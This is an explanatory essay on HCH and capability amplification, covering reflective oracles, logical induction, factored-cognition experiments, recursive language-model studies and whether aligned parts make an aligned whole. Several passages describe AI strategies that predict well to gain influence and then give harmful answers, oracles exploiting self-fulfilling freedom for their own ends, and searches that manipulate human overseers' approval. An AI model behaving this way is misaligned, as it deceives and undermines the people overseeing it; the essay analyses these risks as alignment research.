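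Consider programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle O. Let M be such a program that stops with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, and let P(M = 1) be the probability that it outputs 1. The query (M, r) asks whether this probability is greater than a fraction r. The oracle is reflective if, for every such program and every fraction r from 0 to 1:

- when P(M = 1) > r, O answers 1 with certainty;
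- when P(M = 1) < r, O answers 0 with certainty;
- when P(M = 1) = r, O may answer 1 with any probability.

Each call to the oracle is independent of the others, even if the query is the same. A program can estimate any probability to any precision by repeated halving. If the true value is 0.3, the oracle places it below 1/2, then above 1/4, then below 3/8, and so on.

The contradicting Hugh corresponds to a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer 1 and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer 0 and the program would always output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, in which case the oracle may toss a coin to choose its answer.

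The proof that a reflective oracle exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that return a set of points instead of one. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a list that gives a probability for every oracle query and every program's output. They then ask which lists would be correct one step later:

1. If the list puts a program's probability of outputting 1 above r, the new list must have the oracle answer 1 to that query. If below r, it must have the oracle answer 0. If the two are equal, any probability from 0 to 1 is acceptable.
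2. The new list works out each program's output probability from its next step. For a coin toss, for example, it takes the weighted average of the two states that could follow.

Because the equal case permits a whole interval, the set of a list's correct successors has no gaps and changes without breaks as the list changes. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some list is one of its own correct successors. That list's entries for the queries define a reflective oracle.

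The theorem allows more than one reflective oracle. For example, suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs the answer. That probability can be 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the oracle. Similarly, two drivers who only want to keep to the same side of the road can both keep left, both keep right, or each toss a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that for each equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it. So reflective oracles guarantee that the equation has a solution, but Christiano's class of solutions remains.

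### Putting a limit on the oracle

A reflective oracle is also too powerful to represent a realistic HCH. Hugh could describe a program that runs for 10^100 steps and ask what it outputs, and the oracle would answer correctly in one call. An unlimited tree of people might answer the same question, as the results on complexity classes suggest, but a tree with a budget could not.

Giving each query its own time limit is not enough, because a chain of queries that each stay within their limits can still simulate a computation of any length. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* gives the example of a program that receives a number n and simulates some very long computation for n steps. If the computation has not finished, the program queries the oracle for its own output on input 2^n. Writing down 2^n takes only about n binary digits, so the program always has time to make the query. If n starts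 at 10, the next call simulates 1,024 steps and the one after that about 10^308.

The remedy is to set one limit at the start for the whole chain. Every program must run within that limit and ask no query longer than it allows. If a program breaks the rule, the oracle may answer anything. Only finitely many queries remain, so there should be an equilibrium among them. One reader commented that the existence proof did not seem rigorous, but expected it to work.

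Abram Demski, who co-wrote "Embedded Agency", has modelled HCH with a bounded reflective oracle of this general kind. In his model, HCH is a program that simulates a human who has access to the oracle and uses it only to consult simulations of himself. The limit on each program's running time corresponds to Hugh's hour, and a limit on the size of the call tree corresponds to his budget of consultations. HCH can also carry out any program that uses the bounded oracle, because the people in HCH can follow the program's steps and consult a copy whenever the program calls the oracle.

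Demski's model gives "a human consulting HCH" a precise meaning, but only if some program can simulate the human. It also gives a unique answer if Hugh has to divide his remaining budget among his copies and each consultation uses some of it, because no chain of consultations can then return to the same question with the same budget. If the same limit applies at every node instead, chains can loop and there may be multiple equilibria.

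### HCH as one moment of a longer process

Demski used the bounded oracle to compare HCH with logical induction, a theory of how to hold reasonable beliefs about mathematical and other claims before there has been time to prove them. Logical induction works like a betting market in which programs trade shares in statements. A share pays one dollar if its statement turns out to be true, and its price is the probability assigned to that statement. The main requirement is that no trader with limited computing time can exploit the market by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

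Each day's prices are a fixed point, because they have to balance the trades that traders make in response. In a version that uses bounded reflective oracles, each trader is a strategy for answering questions with the oracle's help. A trader can also consult the market, which consists of the traders themselves. Some traders may mostly copy the market and make small corrections, while others work out their own answers. Traders that do well gain influence over later prices.

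In Demski's picture, HCH is a single moment of thought, however many consultations its tree contains, because every node is the same person with the same habits. Suppose Hugh has never thought of adding up a long list of numbers by splitting it in half. A market that included this strategy would give it more weight after it had been right a few times. HCH has no way to learn the strategy, and each new copy of Hugh starts without the idea.

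A commenter questioned whether the traders could consult the market, since a bounded oracle seemed to work only on programs with smaller bounds. The objection holds if each call must have a smaller bound than the one before, but a single bound shared by the whole chain would allow circular calls.

Logical induction also has a theorem showing that a logical inductor trusts its future opinions more than its present ones, which gives a formal reason to endorse further thinking. HCH has no comparable result. HCH is a fixed point, so consulting it once more brings no improvement. One can instead approach it in steps, starting with a person alone, then a person who consults a person, and so on. Demski hoped that someone could prove, under plausible assumptions about the human, that each step deserves more trust than the last. The contradicting Hugh shows that some such assumption is necessary,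 because his answer reverses at each step.

HCH has one practical advantage over logical induction, which is that it can amplify anyone whose answers we can obtain, even if we don't know how they reach them. To amplify an agent with logical induction, we need to know something about the structure of its beliefs. Demski did not know how to define the amplified version of a particular human within logical induction.

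Christiano replied that the two main ways to get better predictions are trial and error, as in logical induction, and deliberation, as in HCH. Trial and error works eventually, but it does not optimize what people want unless they happen to want the criterion it satisfies. Strategies that pursue goals of their own, which he called consequentialists, will also generally take control of it. Such a strategy could predict well for years to gain influence and then give a few harmful answers. The market in logical induction would eventually reduce the strategy's influence, but perhaps only after the damage. In deliberation, the goals can come from the original person, who may be strong enough to keep such strategies from taking over. Christiano said the drawback of deliberation is that nobody knows whether it works.

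Demski thought the line between trial and error and careful thinking was less sharp, because weighing several hypotheses by how well they predict is part of both. He also distinguished the algorithm from the criterion. He agreed that the algorithm, which runs many programs without knowing which are useful, would be unhelpful as a design. But the criterion describes what it means to revise beliefs rationally over time, whatever process does the revising. He added that the theory allows a formal version of Christiano's hope that a strong enough deliberator can suppress harmful competition among its parts.

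Demski's distinction answers the claim that logical induction is irrelevant to deliberation. The worry about a few harmful answers remains, because a theorem that limits long-run losses can still hold after one disastrous mistake.

### Recent theory of agents that predict themselves

Since that exchange, the theory of reflective oracles has become more rigorous and more general. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem in game theory. A Bayesian player can learn to predict the other players if the player's beliefs give their actual strategies nonzero probability. But the others are reasoning about the player in the same way, so the problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players whose beliefs range over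 that class.

Wyeth and colleagues constructed such a class, which contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for all reasonable beliefs over the class. Bayesian players who know the game and play it repeatedly converge to approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain much by changing strategy. If the players don't know the game, a similar result holds when they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. Suitable strategies are also limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge on the right values, although it may never be able to compute how close they are.

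Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, applied related mathematics to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent's hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent. The usual class of hypotheses is too small for this, as it is for AIXI, because it leaves out every universe that contains the agent.

Meulemans and colleagues solved this problem with reflective oracles and also with a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor gives the predictions of one weighted average over all programs that can consult it, rather than answering questions about individual programs. Those predictions depend on the programs, whose behaviour depends on the predictions, so they had to prove that a consistent solution exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor does not assign made-up outputs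 to programs that run forever. The drawback is that all agents must share the same initial beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

Their agents can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. Two identical agents can therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. This is relevant to HCH because its nodes also have to choose alike. But the cooperation depends on evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what taking it would indicate, and HCH's definition doesn't ensure that Hugh accepts that theory.

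The newest work, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), concerns only prediction. It studies a predictor that belongs to the class of hypotheses it averages over. If a hypothesis has a description 10 bits long, the predictor gives every sequence at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the hypothesis gives it, however long the sequence. The predictors in Solomonoff induction, the classical version of this theory, and in its variants built on deterministic oracles have the same guarantee. Unlike those predictors, the one with a reflective oracle makes forecasts that a program with the same oracle can compute to a chosen precision, so new hypotheses in the class can use them.

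Kusum also showed that the predictor can learn rules that cover only part of what it sees. If every even-numbered digit in a sequence repeats the digit before it, the predictor learns the repetition even if the other digits are unpredictable. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor elsewhere, like a trader who corrects the market only on familiar topics.

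Together, these results show that an agent with unlimited computing power can have consistent beliefs about a world that contains it and others like it. This answers one of the objections from embedded agency in principle, but not for an agent smaller than its world. The results establish much less about HCH. If a program can simulate Hugh, one of these predictors could learn to predict him, but no theorem proves that his answers are wise. Most of the guarantees also apply only after enough observations, whereas HCH answers each question without learning from the result.

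### Reporting every answer that could hold

None of these constructions selects a good solution when there are several. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposed removing the choice among them. In its example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. Announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct, though the solution at 0.8 is unstable. An oracle that picks one of these numbers is making a decision about her company, and a capable system might learn to use that freedom for its own ends.

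Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set C. The reader may narrow C down to any smaller set C′ and act on that. A set is self-consistent if it contains exactly the results that such readings can produce:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Enlarging C can only add results, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest self-consistent set. To find it, one starts with the probability when the oracle announces nothing, adds the probability that results from announcing that value, and repeats until the set stops growing, which can take infinitely many steps.

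Heitzig was writing about oracles whose answers change the outside world, but the method also applies to Hugh's loops. Suppose again that Hugh says "yes" 80% of the time without help. If he copies the machine, the smallest set contains only 0.8. If he contradicts it, announcing 0.8 leads to 0.2. In that case, if answers must be intervals and Hugh reacts to an interval as he would to its midpoint, the result is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8.

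The rule fully determines the machine's answer, but it builds that answer up from Hugh's unaided guess, so it does not make the answer any better. Heitzig also gives a variant that includes every single value that would be self-consistent. For the Hugh who copies the machine, that is the whole range from 0 to 1. Neither version removes the need for Hugh to ask a smaller question.

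## Whether hard problems can be solved in small pieces

HCH could give one definite answer to every question and still be useless, because people with an hour each might make no progress on hard problems. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Rafael Harth wrote that it is unclear whether HCH with an hour per node would be superintelligent for even one choice of human. He thought this depended on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis.

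### A claim that experiments can test

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the hypothesis that many people, each working for 15 minutes with a computer, could answer difficult questions together, even though most of them would not know the overall question. In its thought experiment, you have 15 minutes to answer a question alone, which is enough time to look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations. But if the question is what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken, and you have never heard of that field of physics, you won't have time to learn enough to answer.

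Each piece therefore has to be solvable by someone who doesn't know the wider task. A worker helping with a physics problem might not know that it is about physics. In most real teams, however, everyone knows what the team is trying to do.

An experimenter testing the hypothesis has to fix the task, the workers, their time limit and what they may pass on, and then compare the result with a baseline, such as one person working alone. A success shows that people can divide that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be a better way to divide it that nobody tried.

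HCH depends on the hypothesis holding very widely. If an answer requires a step that nobody can finish in an hour or split further, the tree cannot produce the answer, however well it handles everything else. But the tree is allowed to be extremely wasteful, because supporters never intended anyone to run it. They only need a trained model to give similar answers efficiently.

### From no calculus to general relativity

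The most specific claim anyone has made about how far this could go is Christiano's guess that cousin_it's ten-level tree might get from no calculus to general relativity. With one day and ten queries per node, the total labour is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10^9 = (10^10 − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

or about 3 million person-years.

That is equivalent to about 12,000 people working every day for 250 years, roughly the time between the invention of calculus and Einstein's theory. So the amount of labour is not obviously too small. The way the tree divides it is less encouraging, because a billion of the nodes, 90% of the total, are on the bottom level, where each has one day to work and nobody to consult.

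Christiano was cautious about the guess, saying that it depends on the human and that "it's hard to know". He did not reply in the thread to cousin_it's objection that one day is too short to become fluent in calculus.

The objection is that nodes may spend too much of their time catching up. Suppose each node has t hours and needs c of them to learn what others have already worked out before it can contribute anything. That leaves t − c hours for new work. If c is a tenth of t, the tree loses a tenth of its labour. But if c is as large as t, no node has time for new work, and adding more nodes doesn't help.

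Supporters answer that no single node has to learn all the background knowledge, because the tree can divide the knowledge as well as the work. One node might pass on "the theory that satisfies conditions A and B" while a second node handles condition A and a third handles condition B. Supporters also argue that anything people can formalize can be divided this way. In their view, intuition only helps a person reach conclusions faster than formal rules would, and the tree has enough time to use the slower method.

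### The Hessian-free challenge

Yudkowsky tried to name a problem that this process could not solve. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he imagined copies of an agent that each run for one day. The agent starts out knowing only concrete arithmetic but can understand algebra by the end of the day. He asked how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives (how fast the slope of the error is changing) without writing out the full table of them, the Hessian.

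He chose Hessian-free optimization, which he knew was already out of date, because it has no simple metaphor. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he could think of no comparable picture that would let someone without calculus use the method in a design. Even if such a picture existed, he thought someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

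Yudkowsky ruled out in advance any solution in which the agents simply operate a Turing machine that runs a more intelligent program, because none of them would understand the computation. He compared such an agent to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine. The complexity results for HCH therefore don't address his objection, because their proofs use nodes that follow a machine's rules one symbol at a time. The reply about formalization has a similar weakness. If each node manipulates a few formulas without knowing what they are for, the tree may produce the right answer, but it is unclear whose judgment the answer reflects.

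Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle this was to run the experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018, so he did not mean testing that literal example. He thought systems could do things that looked even harder to him, but he wasn't sure which tasks Yudkowsky would consider harder. He said the dispute was about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to find simple tasks on which they would make different predictions.

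Such a test is also hard to run fairly with today's models, because they have read many textbooks. A team of them that produced Hessian-free optimization would not have started from arithmetic. A fair test would need intelligent workers who don't know the relevant mathematics, and those are easier to find among people than among models.

Yudkowsky also argued that amplification can't take an agent beyond what it would reach with unlimited thought. He imagined a neural network that plays Go and finds somewhat better moves if it runs for longer. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 rounds, then runs that one for 200 more rounds, and so on. If the original network would eventually stop improving, so does the whole series, because it gets no outside information about which moves win. AlphaGo, the program Christiano had offered as a model of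 amplification, could by contrast keep learning from the result of the game.

Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people, even those with only a short time, to eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky was happier with the idea of a civilization of long-lived Christianos. He doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

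### Insight and skill that do not fit in a message

Some abilities seem hard to divide because the person who has them can't explain them. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* gave the example of creative insight, when someone thinks about a problem for hours or years and a solution suddenly comes to mind. The person has probably been building and testing ways of thinking about the problem but can't observe how, so they can't write instructions for a copy of themselves who has only an hour. The commenter suggested that Ought include such tasks in its experiments.

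One reply is to replace insight with search. Hugh can ask a great many copies of himself for ideas, most of which will be useless, and have other copies check each idea. This is very inefficient, but it requires only that people can recognize a good solution and that checking a solution is easier to divide than finding one. It also works badly when judging an idea requires a deep understanding of the field.

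Learned skill causes similar trouble. An experienced translator may know that a phrase sounds wrong without being able to give a rule. The translator can only use that knowledge when reading the whole sentence. If Hugh sends each word to a different copy, none of the copies can use it.

Supporters can accept that the tree loses this knowledge, because they want the tree to learn from data. It could study examples of good translation and work out the patterns again. This depends on whether Hugh could still work them out if he had never trained as a translator. That is Christiano's idea of universality again, which supporters hope is true but nobody has yet proved.

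In the same thread, Christiano said that copying expertise by imitation, or delegating a task to a human, raises different problems from reinforcement learning, and that these problems may not all have clean answers. The commenter objected that a developer could build a version of amplification that uses larger pieces and keeps the translator's skill. That version would outperform the careful one, so a method meant to be competitive should be able to match it.

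Christiano lists this problem first among the things that might doom his approach. Some important parts of thinking might be "too big to safely learn from a human" and also impossible to divide safely.

### What companies suggest

Wentworth thinks there is already plenty of evidence that people are bad at dividing intellectual work. Companies have strong reasons to do it well, and in his experience they often fail even when everyone means well. He gives the example of a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but together they usually write a worse contract than one person who knows both would. Product designers and programmers have the same trouble.

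An engineer gave a similar account of a project where he worked on the algorithms, the laser specifications, the electronics and the users' requirements, though he was not the best person for any of these jobs. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with the laser was to change the algorithm, and someone had to know about both to see this. He thought replacing ten such people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

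The usual defence is that HCH removes the main causes of failure in companies. All the workers want the same thing, so nobody exaggerates their own contribution, and labour is free, so any number of copies can work on coordination. Much of economic theory attributes the inefficiency of organizations to conflicts of interest, which copies of Hugh would not have.

Wentworth replied that even people who share a goal have to find out how much their choices burden one another. In one example from the discussion, housemates early in the Covid pandemic trusted each other to be honest but spent hours every week negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed that each person would pay the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on. This eliminated most of the negotiation, even though nobody had been trying to cheat. Wentworth also said that startups of about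 20 people had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though most employees wanted the company to succeed.

His argument is persuasive as a warning against assuming that good intentions are enough, but it is weaker as a prediction about HCH, because no company has ever had unlimited staff who begin each day with identical knowledge. The lawyer and the business owner differ from the start, whereas two copies of Hugh start to differ only when one reads something the other has not, although on difficult problems this will happen within the first hour.

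Wentworth accepts that groups do many things no individual could, and points to production lines and competitive markets as good ways of dividing work. But he claims that people cannot do this for problems in general. Using the method to align AI would mean dividing every subproblem that came up, and one failure could spoil the result.

### Experiments with human workers

In an experiment described in *solving math problems by relay*, researchers asked people to solve programming problems in relay between September and November 2018. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to a new player who had not seen the problem. The players solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

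One player's account shows why catching up mattered so much. Some problems were easy to understand, so the player could continue from the previous notes. Others came with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but not what to do next, and reading it could take the full ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. For example, one problem needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Finding a bug was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

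In at least one document, the players worked out for themselves that some of them should only organize the notes for later players. Longer explanations do not always make notes better. A commenter mentioned a study in which people passed on strategies for using a tool, and receiving a theory of how it worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

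Wentworth took the relay as confirmation of what he expected. One of its organizers thought it showed little about factored cognition, because the problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulty. The relay is also a better test of handing over a project than of delegating parts of it, which is what happens in HCH. When Hugh asks a copy a question, he is still there to receive the answer, and he remembers why he asked. In the relay, each player left for good, so later players had to learn the purpose of the work from the notes.

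Ought (2020) tested a different skill, judging an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four judges assessed each step, and the system accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

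A tree of depth 0 contained only the claim, depth 1 added quotations, and depth 2 added subclaims between the two. The main analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. For each depth, Ought chose the settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true:

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
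| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time, so the arguments helped. But the results do not establish that depth 2 is better than depth 1, and Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. At depth 2, the best settings rejected a claim if, on any step, almost the most sceptical judge gave it less than a 23% chance. Accuracy fell to 59% with a more ordinary rule that used the 25th percentile of the judgments and a threshold of 50%.

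The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, which called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", sounded convincing. The full review made it clear that they were older, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but this evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. Other reviews praised a film without saying it was good. A reader could tell from a whole paragraph that the reviewer liked it, but no single sentence was strong evidence.

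Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better, and planned to let the second expert write explanations as well as choose quotations. This could plausibly help with the question about the activists, since one sentence could have summarized the evidence about their age. A summary of a reviewer's tone is harder to check, because the judge has to trust the person who read the paragraph.

Neither experiment is strong evidence against factored cognition. The teams were small, the trees were shallow, and Ought had chosen hard tasks because success on them would have been useful. An experiment designed to refute factored cognition would have started with easier tasks, where failure would be more surprising.

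### When somebody already knows how to split the task

Experiments with AI models have gone much better when the designers decided how to divide the task. In 2021, OpenAI trained models to summarize books by summarizing short passages, then summarizing those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The split follows the order of the pages. But the summary of chapter 2 may leave out a detail that seems unimportant there and turns out to matter in chapter 30.

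Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this approach much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575. Single language models had managed five or six disks before their success rate fell to zero.

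Their system gives every move to a separate model call. Each call receives only the information required for that move and passes the new position to the next call. The system completed the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake, using fairly small models without special training in reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to find out whether language models can carry out a very long task reliably.

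The difficulty in such a task is that small errors accumulate. If each step is 99.9% reliable and one mistake ruins everything, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

At 99% per step, it is about 0.004%.

Voting can reduce these errors. Suppose three workers each have a 1% chance of error, and their errors are independent. In the worst case, where workers who err all give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong if at least two of them err:

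3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to about 74%.

Meyerson and colleagues used a stronger rule, which keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is correct with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

For p = 0.99, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

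| Required lead k | Chance of error per step | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only slightly more than four calls per step on average. So few calls are enough because each vote is on a single move. Voting on complete solutions would not work, since almost no attempt would be correct from start to finish.

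This arithmetic assumes independent errors. Suppose that on one step in 1,000 the instructions are misleading and every copy makes the same mistake, while other errors are independent and the total is still 1%. A vote of three then leaves an error of about 0.12%, compared with 0.03% if all errors were independent, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps is 29%. Adding more voters cannot raise that chance above 37%, because they all fail on the misleading steps.

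Voting among exact copies of Hugh is useless because they all make the same errors. A language model's output is partly random, so its errors are somewhat independent between calls, but several calls can still make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discard answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because these may also indicate bad reasoning. This removes some shared errors but misses those in answers without warning signs.

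Voting would also greatly reduce the number of different questions cousin_it's tree could cover. If all 1,111,111,111 nodes had to be right, each could make an error only about once in 1.6 billion questions for the tree to have an even chance of success. Hugh could ask three copies each question, but with ten queries he could then ask only three different questions. If copies given the same question split it in the same way, the whole tree would cover just 29,524 different questions. In practice, Hugh would have to notice bad answers himself, and some wrong answers would have to be harmless.

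Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers agree. The system counts only exact matches, which works when each answer moves a disk to a peg. But proposals for a research project may share an idea and differ in every sentence. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether answers mean the same thing, though this would add another source of error.

They also assume that somebody has already defined the steps, and describe finding a good decomposition automatically as a separate open question. Their result is strong evidence that a long chain of small steps can be reliable, but we can infer little from it about the Hessian-free challenge, where nobody has written down the steps.

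### Models that choose their own pieces

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, left more of the splitting to the model. They store a long input as a variable in a programming environment, and at first show the model only basic facts about it, such as its length. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, divide it, and call other models on the pieces. The code can loop over thousands of passages, so the model does not have to write each request, and the replies are stored in other variables. These variables are close to the pointers Ought proposed for HCH, because they let the model pass on data without reading it.

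The same study includes a comparison between one model working alone and one that can delegate. At depth 0, the model has the programming environment but cannot call others. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths those it calls can make calls of their own. GPT-5 directed the work and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls. The scores are out of 100:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
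| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions that draw on several of 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Labelling and combining nearly every entry in a list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Combining nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

For the documents, almost all of the improvement came from the programming environment. The input was far too long for GPT-5 to read directly, but a model that could search it with code had little need to delegate. Delegation mattered much more for the list. The environment alone lowered the score, while the environment with delegation raised it by 20 points. Code can find a word in a list but cannot interpret the entries, so the model benefits from delegating the reading.

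The list task has only 50 questions and the pairs task only 20, so a difference of two or three points means little. The advantage of delegation also depended on the model. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder, an open model, delegation raised its score on the list task from 43.5 to 48.0 but lowered its score on the code questions from 66 to 56.

Deeper recursion has produced conflicting results. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the work with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls again improved accuracy on complex tasks, but a second level reduced it. On simple searches, even one level made performance worse. In one comparison, the running time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5 seconds. Since Zhang and colleagues found steady gains from depth on the pairs task, the value of another level probably depends on both the task and the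 model's judgment about when to delegate. HCH's results depend just as much on that judgment, though its definition assumes nothing about it.

A model can learn some of this judgment. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of a larger model working in this way on unrelated tasks. Its scores on the four tasks improved by a median of 28%. The training focused on directing the work, because answering a single call is much like answering any other question.

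Another study, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), uses a stricter arrangement that looks more like weak HCH. When a model opens a subproblem, it sees only the text for that subproblem and returns only the answer to the call above. Anything else it learned is lost, just as what a copy of Hugh learned is lost when that copy stops existing.

In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the input already contains natural pieces, such as files, documents and list entries. The model has to notice them and decide what to ask about each one, which is more than the Towers of Hanoi system had to do. Someone who knows only algebra and wants to train a neural network faster has no such pieces to start from. They would have to invent the concept of a derivative and then recognize that it was worth passing on.

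## Whether trustworthy parts make a trustworthy whole

Even if a tree of Hughs could split up the hardest problems, its answer might still harm the person who asked, although every node would want to help them. Subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against its goals, usually concerns a part with bad goals. In HCH all the parts have good goals, but those goals may not influence what the tree does as a whole.

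### Good people running a bad program

Yudkowsky argues this in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* by reversing a thought experiment of the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined a person in a room who speaks only English and follows rules for rearranging Chinese symbols. The room produces good Chinese, but the person understands none of it, so Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thinks the room can understand Chinese even if the person can't. But in that case, the person's wishes don't carry over to the room either. If the room orders a meal in Chinese, the person has no say in what it orders.

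If good people each operate one element of a Turing machine, their goodness doesn't make the program good. Letting them break the rules whenever they see fit doesn't help, because none of them can tell which symbol would lead to a better outcome. Similarly, a clerk who adds up columns of figures can't tell from the figures whether the work is for a charity or a fraud.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large collection of small agents would look like before training compresses it into one model. By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano described people who live for a single day, pass around one another's phone numbers and have no idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps not inappropriate.

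The argument depends on two premises, that good intentions govern only the consequences a person understands and that a capable tree contains understanding that no single node has. That may be why Yudkowsky was happier with a civilization of long-lived Christianos, whose members would have time to learn what they were doing together.

Christiano replied that he had never claimed that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that select among many possibilities by some score. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing such optimization, and repeat.

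For example, suppose every copy of Hugh reviews plans honestly, but one plan in 10,000 is worded so that any copy who reads it approves it, whatever its merits. If the copies review ten plans, the chance that they meet such a plan is about 0.1%. If they review 100,000, the chance rises above 99.99%, and Hugh favors such plans if he adopts the one with the most approval.

In Yudkowsky's own example, the collection runs a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to maximize its members' approval. He expected the search to "hack" the members, since people are not secure systems. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and said that amplification works only if it can improve capability without such optimization.

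Christiano assumes that people can build powerful thinking without relying on dangerous searches. This is least plausible for the problems that are hardest to divide. For example, a search through ideas from many copies of a person could replace insight, but it is safe only if the copies who judge the ideas are hard to fool.

Eric Langlois, an entrant in *Prize for probable problems*, doubted that people would avoid such searches in practice. It is easy and tempting to ask what an action would lead to, ask how good that outcome is, and repeat. This fails if the human misjudges some outcomes. He thought rules for using the tree safely would be no easier to write than rules for using an ordinary computer safely.

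Yudkowsky's example refutes the general claim that good parts make a good whole, but Christiano never made that claim. The example also doesn't explain where the harmful program comes from. People who unknowingly carry out long division do no harm, so someone or something has to choose a worse program for them. But removing harmful searches would not prevent every accident. Suppose one node recommends a drug for a patient's pain and another recommends a drug for their blood pressure. If the drugs are safe separately but dangerous together, nobody finds out unless some node thinks to ask about the combination.

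### How much each node should see

A harmful program can also come from outside the tree, in a document or message that a node reads. High-bandwidth oversight lets each node read about as much as a person normally would, such as a page or a whole conversation. Low-bandwidth oversight restricts each node to a piece too small to hold a manipulative argument.

Longer messages expose Hugh to many more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are a million possible two-word messages, so researchers could conceivably check how Hugh responds to each one. There are 10^900 possible 300-word messages, and nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of them.

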